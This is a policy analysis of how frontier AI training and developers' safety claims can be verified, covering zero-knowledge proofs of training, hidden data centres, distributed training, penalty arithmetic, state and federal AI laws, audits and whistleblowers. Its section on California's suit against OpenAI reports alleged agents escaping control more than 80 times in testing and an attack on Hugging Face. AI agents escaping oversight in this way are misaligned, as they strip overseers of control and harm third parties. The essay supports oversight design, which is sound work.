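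In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away. They estimated it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run.

The developer saves work by proving only part of the calculation. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its initial weights and a description of the model. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a device on the network independently hashes the traffic between groups of chips. The auditor then picks a training step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the numbers is consistent with the published hashes.

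A sample of 4,605 numbers has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all the numbers. It would miss an error that affects only one number in 10,000 about 63% of the time, so the check is reliable only if cheating requires changing many numbers.

The developer could also commit in advance to a maximum amount of compute. Each proof would include a running total, and the proofs would fail if the total exceeded the maximum. Regulators would then have a declaration that the developer couldn't easily falsify, at least for that run, instead of one they have to take on trust.

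Several assumptions support the 36-month estimate:

- **Repeatable training.** The developer's chips must give exactly the same result each time. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. But the largest runs often split individual layers across several chips, and existing methods of making that repeatable cost 64% to 89% of the chips' communication speed. The estimate assumes that someone will write better software.
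- **A simple kind of training.** The design covers only the pre-training of models that use all their parameters on every token, in one data centre. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, or reinforcement learning.
- **Progress on 13 open problems.** The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. The paper states that nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. It presumably means with the number formats that chips really use, since it also cites proofs for larger models that rely on converted arithmetic.

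If the proof of backpropagation is impossible at that scale, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to rethink the whole design. Nobody has yet demonstrated the proof even on a model with about 1/400,000 as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model. It therefore seems fair to describe the research plan as "possible", but its 36-month schedule looks optimistic. A proof of concept in mid-2029 might also cover only part of the training of the models that developers are building by then.

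| Method | Likely cost | What the verifier sees | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots and re-runs | Unmeasured; includes saving and storing checkpoints and running trusted clusters | Hashes, and whether the checks passed | No |
| Liu and Sharma's signed chain | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory on a 2-billion-parameter model | A certificate, plus any steps opened for checking | Yes, for models up to 2 billion parameters |
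| Network recording | A few engineers for a few months for a demonstration device; Cankaya's target for a full system is below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally below 1% | Hashes and a short verdict | No complete system, though similar taps are on sale for other uses |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | An estimated 2–10% of training cost | Hashes, the proof and any limit the developer has published | No |

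### What one regulator needs, and what rival states need

Many of these measures are designed for two governments that completely distrust each other. A national regulator checking a company has a much easier task.

The regulator can get records from chip sellers and electricity suppliers. If the law allows, it can also enter the building, question staff under penalty and protect whistleblowers. Secrecy laws can bind its inspectors, so the company has less reason to insist that they see only hashes. A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine or a ban.

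A regulator could begin checking for omitted compute use without any new chips. It could compare a company's list of chips with the sellers' lists, ask what each cluster did during the year, and choose 300 jobs at random from the company's scheduling records. For each job, it would request the files and have a small part of the job rerun. If 1% of the entries were false, the sample would probably include at least one, but the inspectors would have to recognise it. The company could still hide chips that it rented abroad through a subsidiary, so regulators in different countries would need to share their chip lists.

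Rival states can rely on very little of this. A government that wants to cheat can order its AI companies, chip designers and electricity suppliers to give the same false account, and can imprison whistleblowers. It can also test ways to get around the equipment on a copy before using them. The inspecting government, in turn, may want to steal the models it is checking. These designs therefore have glass splitters, guards and three separate clusters, which would be excessive for a regulator checking a company.

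Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful that verification can work even between rivals, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. But governments may not use a right of access. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that none has ever done so.

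Shavit warns that the strictest verification can make countries less likely to comply, which is a reason to accept a less strict system. A system with an 80% chance of catching a violation may be enough to deter a government that has a lot to lose from exposure, and more governments might agree to it.

### Hidden data centres and distributed training

Every method so far starts from chips or buildings that the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the larger task into three: stopping violations in monitored facilities, tracking new chips into those facilities, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do.

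Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch has identified facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million. It attributes about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner.

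Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A data centre just too small to be reliably detected this way could therefore train a model above the threshold.

A developer could also spread the work over several buildings. Four sites with 2,500 chips each would draw about 2.5 megawatts per site, and each might look like an ordinary warehouse or office. Scher and Thiergart say advances in distributed training are one of the core difficulties of verification, and suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

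One proposal for sites that inspectors know about is to limit how fast data can travel in and out. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it would be of little use in a larger training run, which requires chips to exchange updates to the whole model.

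Suppose the slow connection carries 20 megabytes a second. One set of updates for a 200-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, is 400 gigabytes and would take about five and a half hours to send. Sending updates after every step of a million-step training run would take more than 600 years. But some newer methods exchange updates only once every 500 steps or so, which would cut this to about 15 months, and compressing the updates would shorten it further. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the speed limit as training methods improved, and eventually it would interfere with ordinary customers.

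Inspectors can't check a site they don't know about. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the stock of hidden chips from growing, and those already hidden would slowly become obsolete. Until then, the best chance of discovering a secret data centre may be a report from someone who knows about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 20 people know, it is about 18%.

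## Legal duties and penalties for false attestations

Technical checks and informants can reveal that a developer's statement is false, but the law largely determines the consequences for the developer. A law can require a named person to sign an attestation, require the attestation to be truthful, give somebody the right to inspect the evidence, and penalize false statements. As of December 2026, none of the main laws, bills and agreements on advanced AI did all four for developers' own safety claims.

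### When a penalty deters

Suppose a false statement would be worth *G* to a developer, *p* is the chance that someone discovers and proves it, and *F* is the penalty. Lying loses the developer money on average if

$$p \times F > G.$$

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $1 billion a week. If an honest report would delay a new model by a week, and the delay would cost the developer 1% of that week's revenue, lying is worth about $10 million. A $3 million penalty is too small to deter this even if the state always catches the lie. If the state has a 10% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is $300,000, and the maximum would have to exceed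 $100 million to deter the developer.

Other penalties are much larger. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would allow penalties of $1 million for each day a violation continues.

| Maximum penalty | Amount for this developer | Chance of discovery needed to deter a $10 million lie |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
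| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 11% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 0.7% |

Courts and regulators often impose less than the maximum penalty. It is also unclear whether a false statement on a website would count as a new violation for each day it stayed there.

Exposure has other costs, which the formula omits. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may sue, and employees may leave. If these costs add up to *R*, the condition becomes

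$$p \times (F + R) > G.$$

Suppose customers who felt deceived cancelled contracts worth 1% of the developer's annual revenue, or $500 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be about $50 million, five times the gain from lying, and a $3 million fine would add little to it. But customers will cancel only if they hear about the lie and can buy a similar model elsewhere. A small fine may therefore be useful mainly because a public authority has to prove the statement false to impose it.

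The formula also treats the developer as one person. An executive may earn a bonus from an early launch and leave before anyone discovers the lie, while the company pays the fine. This is the best argument for requiring a named person to sign the attestation.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the New York and Illinois laws, it covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report on each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the report must give the results of the company's risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. About every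 three months, developers must also send the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should cover interviews and press releases as well as the required reports. Before passing the bill, legislators added an exception for good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals also included third-party audits.

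The good-faith exception protects a developer that makes an honest mistake. It shouldn't protect one that signs before finishing its tests, because even a sincere belief that the model is safe is hard to defend as reasonable at that point.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair concern about interviews and blog posts, where a company can say nothing about it. In its transparency reports, a company must address the listed subjects, but it can do so vaguely.

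The ban is also narrow, because a risk is "catastrophic" only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The ban would not cover a false claim that a model rarely invents legal citations, although ordinary consumer law might.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois uses the same deadline and is the first state to require an annual audit.

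The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, along with any other material the audit reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The audit covers compliance with the Act's entire section on frameworks and reports, including the ban on false statements, so the auditor should also check whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were truthful.

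The developer can forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing copies. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't keep evidence will struggle to justify a critical finding, or to show a regulator later that the work was sound.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer states | Risk framework, report on each new model, risks from internal use, serious incidents | Similar, plus a registration statement | Similar, plus a registration statement |
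| Who signs | The company; no named executive | The company; no named executive | The company; the lead auditor signs the audit |
| Who checks | State authorities | State authorities | An outside auditor, every year, and state authorities |
| Auditor independence | No audit | No audit | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on the result |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
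| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

None of the three laws requires a chief executive to personally certify a transparency report. They also don't appear to require developers to state their training compute, even though the compute threshold determines whether the laws apply. A developer that wrongly estimated its model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁵ operations could conclude that it had nothing to report, and never have to tell the state how it reached that figure.

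### The EU, the FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The code of practice under the EU's AI Act explains how developers of the most capable models can meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta has refused. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also arrange independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

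The Commission can demand documents and test a model directly or through experts it appoints. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. This second check would expose a weak framework even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

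The licensed verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the government's copy first. The verifier's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate, omitted nothing material and complied with the rules on conflicts of interest. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The same deadline would apply if the verifier concluded that something the developer had told the government after an assessment was no longer accurate.

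However, the bill's ban on false statements is weaker than the ones in California and Illinois. It covers only false statements a developer makes "knowingly" in a transparency report, so the government would have to prove what the developer knew. A stricter rule penalises any material misrepresentation or omission in a developer's response to a verifier's assessment.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and is aimed at the three state laws. Replacing three sets of rules with one would save companies work. But if the bill passed before Illinois's audits began in 2028, they might never start, and the federal system would still need regulations and licensed verifiers.

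The White House Accord is voluntary, so no court can fine a company merely for breaking it. But a false announcement about it could still be unlawful. For example, if a company told customers it had hired an auditor when it hadn't, a state could sue under ordinary consumer law.

| | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer states | Safety framework, risks of each model, serious incidents | Framework, report on each model, risks from internal use, serious incidents | A promise to adopt controls, audits and board oversight |
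| Who signs | The company | The company; lead auditors and verifiers sign their own reports | Company executives |
| Who checks | AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases | A yearly auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers | An outside auditor and a board committee |
| Auditor independence | The code asks for independent evaluators | No financial interest in either direction; licensed verifiers must be independent of the AI industry | No legally binding standard |
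| What the public sees | Summaries, where the code considers them necessary | Model reports, and redacted audits and assessments | No legal duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | A bill | Signed, voluntary |

### Who may see an unredacted audit report

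In Illinois, the auditor and the developer have the full audit report, but the developer only has to send the state a redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. If the developer redacted how long monitoring of a model had failed, an official would lack a number needed to decide whether to impose a penalty. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

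The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about whether officials get unredacted reports of its yearly audits. One provision gives the Attorney General and the responsible Under Secretary of Commerce access only to a redacted report. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing. By contrast, the bill clearly lets both officials see the full report of a licensed verifier's assessment, and its supporting material, on request. Illinois could adopt that rule without revealing more of a company's secrets to the public.

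### What signatures have achieved elsewhere

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its financial reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, each report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Many executives now ask the managers below them to sign similar statements, so that someone is responsible for each part of the accounts.

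The hospital company HealthSouth was an early test. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, signed a certification in August 2002, went to the authorities in March 2003 and admitted his part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. He received 27 months in prison. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, had signed too but said he hadn't known about the fraud. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew the statement was false, not just that he had signed it. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

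The number of American companies correcting their published accounts fell from about 1,800 in 2006 to fewer than 900 a year in the early 2010s. Certification may have contributed, but the same Act created a regulator for auditors and required audits of internal controls. Some of the corrections around 2006 probably fixed old errors that the new audits had uncovered.

Security attestations by software suppliers have a weaker record. After the attack on SolarWinds, the US government decided that its agencies should buy software only from companies that attested to secure development practices. The government released the attestation form in March 2024, and a supplier's chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign it. Suppliers didn't normally have to attach evidence. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to collect and check evidence, but President Trump cancelled this plan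 in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement, calling the process "unproven and burdensome", and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form.

The government appears never to have published evidence that the form reduced security failures, so the criticism that the form was unproven seems fair. But the government dropped its plan to check the forms before anyone could find out whether checking would make them more useful.

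American defence contractors have a longer record of self-attestation. Since 2020, many have had to score themselves against 110 security requirements and report the result, which can range from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

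One company's case doesn't show how common such errors were. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% had scores below 70, but the survey was funded by CyberSheath, a security company that sells help with these requirements. The Defense Department decided that self-assessment was not enough. It began phasing in a new certification programme in November 2025 and planned to make outside certificates a condition of many more contracts from November 2026. A senior official at each contractor must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

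The department estimated that about 77,000 of 221,000 companies would need an outside certificate, but fewer than 100 organisations could issue one at the time. Even with 100, each would have had to assess about five companies a week to finish in three years. AI audits are harder, but there are only a handful of leading developers, so finding enough auditors should be much easier.

### Employees as a means of detection

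Employees often know that a statement is false long before a regulator suspects it, so protecting those who report it can deter lying as much as more than tripling the fine. Suppose ten employees know, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%, so deterring a lie worth $10 million to the developer would take a penalty of about $55 million. If legal protection raised each employee's chance to 10%, the overall chance would be about 65%, and a penalty of about $15 million would be enough.

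In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, and auditors exposed 10%. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where those who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that rewards help expose fraud.

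The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's main measures. In Illinois, developers may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins explain that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

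But "covered employee" means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who noticed an undeclared training run, or a press officer who knew that a public claim was false, might not qualify. Illinois could fix this by protecting anyone who works for the developer, including contractors.

The state laws also don't appear to offer rewards. Even if Illinois paid an informant 30% of a $3 million penalty, the $900,000 might not compensate a senior AI researcher for losing unvested shares and a career in a small industry. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a danger to public safety, and EU rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no whistleblower protection, which would be a serious omission if the bill replaced the state laws.

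### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office says the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

California's suit against OpenAI alleges false or misleading statements. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security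 deceptive.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly. The figure is a count of losses of control, not of confirmed attacks on other companies.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and says it will keep working constructively with the attorney general. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

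IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. California may have chosen these claims, which are older and broader than SB 53, because SB 53 doesn't fit the facts well. DLA Piper (2025) quotes SB 53's definition of a serious incident, which includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 80 losses of control may therefore not have been reportable on that ground. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a covered model.

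The Unfair Competition Law also suits a case about misleading statements, because the state needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI intended to deceive. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000. It would be much higher if the court counted every misleading message. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh and ordered it to pay $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million.

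The investigation also shows the limits of a right to inspect. Bonta served a subpoena in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state got less from two months of legal demands than METR's team got in six days on site. An auditor with a statutory right to see the files would have been in a stronger position.

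Florida also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026. The state accuses them of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and it wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In November, nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to Atkins's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (2026). That suit may have little chance of succeeding, but a court order stopping a model's development for even a few weeks would cost far more than any fine in the state AI laws.

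### The case against mandatory audits

In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion had spent an average of $4.4 million on their first year of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls. An AI audit could cost more, because it needs scarce experts and takes up engineers' time. But $4.4 million is less than 1% of revenue for the smallest developer Illinois covers, and about 0.01% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

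Cost is a better argument against extending audits to small companies than against auditing the leading ones. It is also a weakness in the Illinois law, because an audit could cost more than the fine for not having one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to obtain the audit among the violations that carry maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million.

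A more serious objection is capture, in which auditors become too sympathetic to the companies they check. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors, and few firms will qualify. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this through licensing. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to report bad news. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible, since one disaster could bankrupt any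 verifier and few would otherwise take the work. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence. A limit on damages would give verifiers more reason to be careful than near-total immunity would.

Critics also expect box-ticking, and experience with financial controls partly supports them. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) found that among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weaknesses in their controls, only about a third had disclosed those weaknesses at the time. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer had a policy, a committee and a training course without checking whether these measures were catching dangerous models.

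A compliance audit can still reveal things that the public can't discover. Suppose a framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before employees use it, and the auditor finds that three of ten models skipped the test. That finding would be useful even if the framework was poor. But the auditor should explain in plain language what the audit didn't cover, because a customer might otherwise read "substantially complied" as "safe".

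There is time to find out how serious these problems are. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one. If the companies behind the White House Accord publish the costs and findings of their first outside audits, Illinois will have a year of evidence before its own audit requirement begins.
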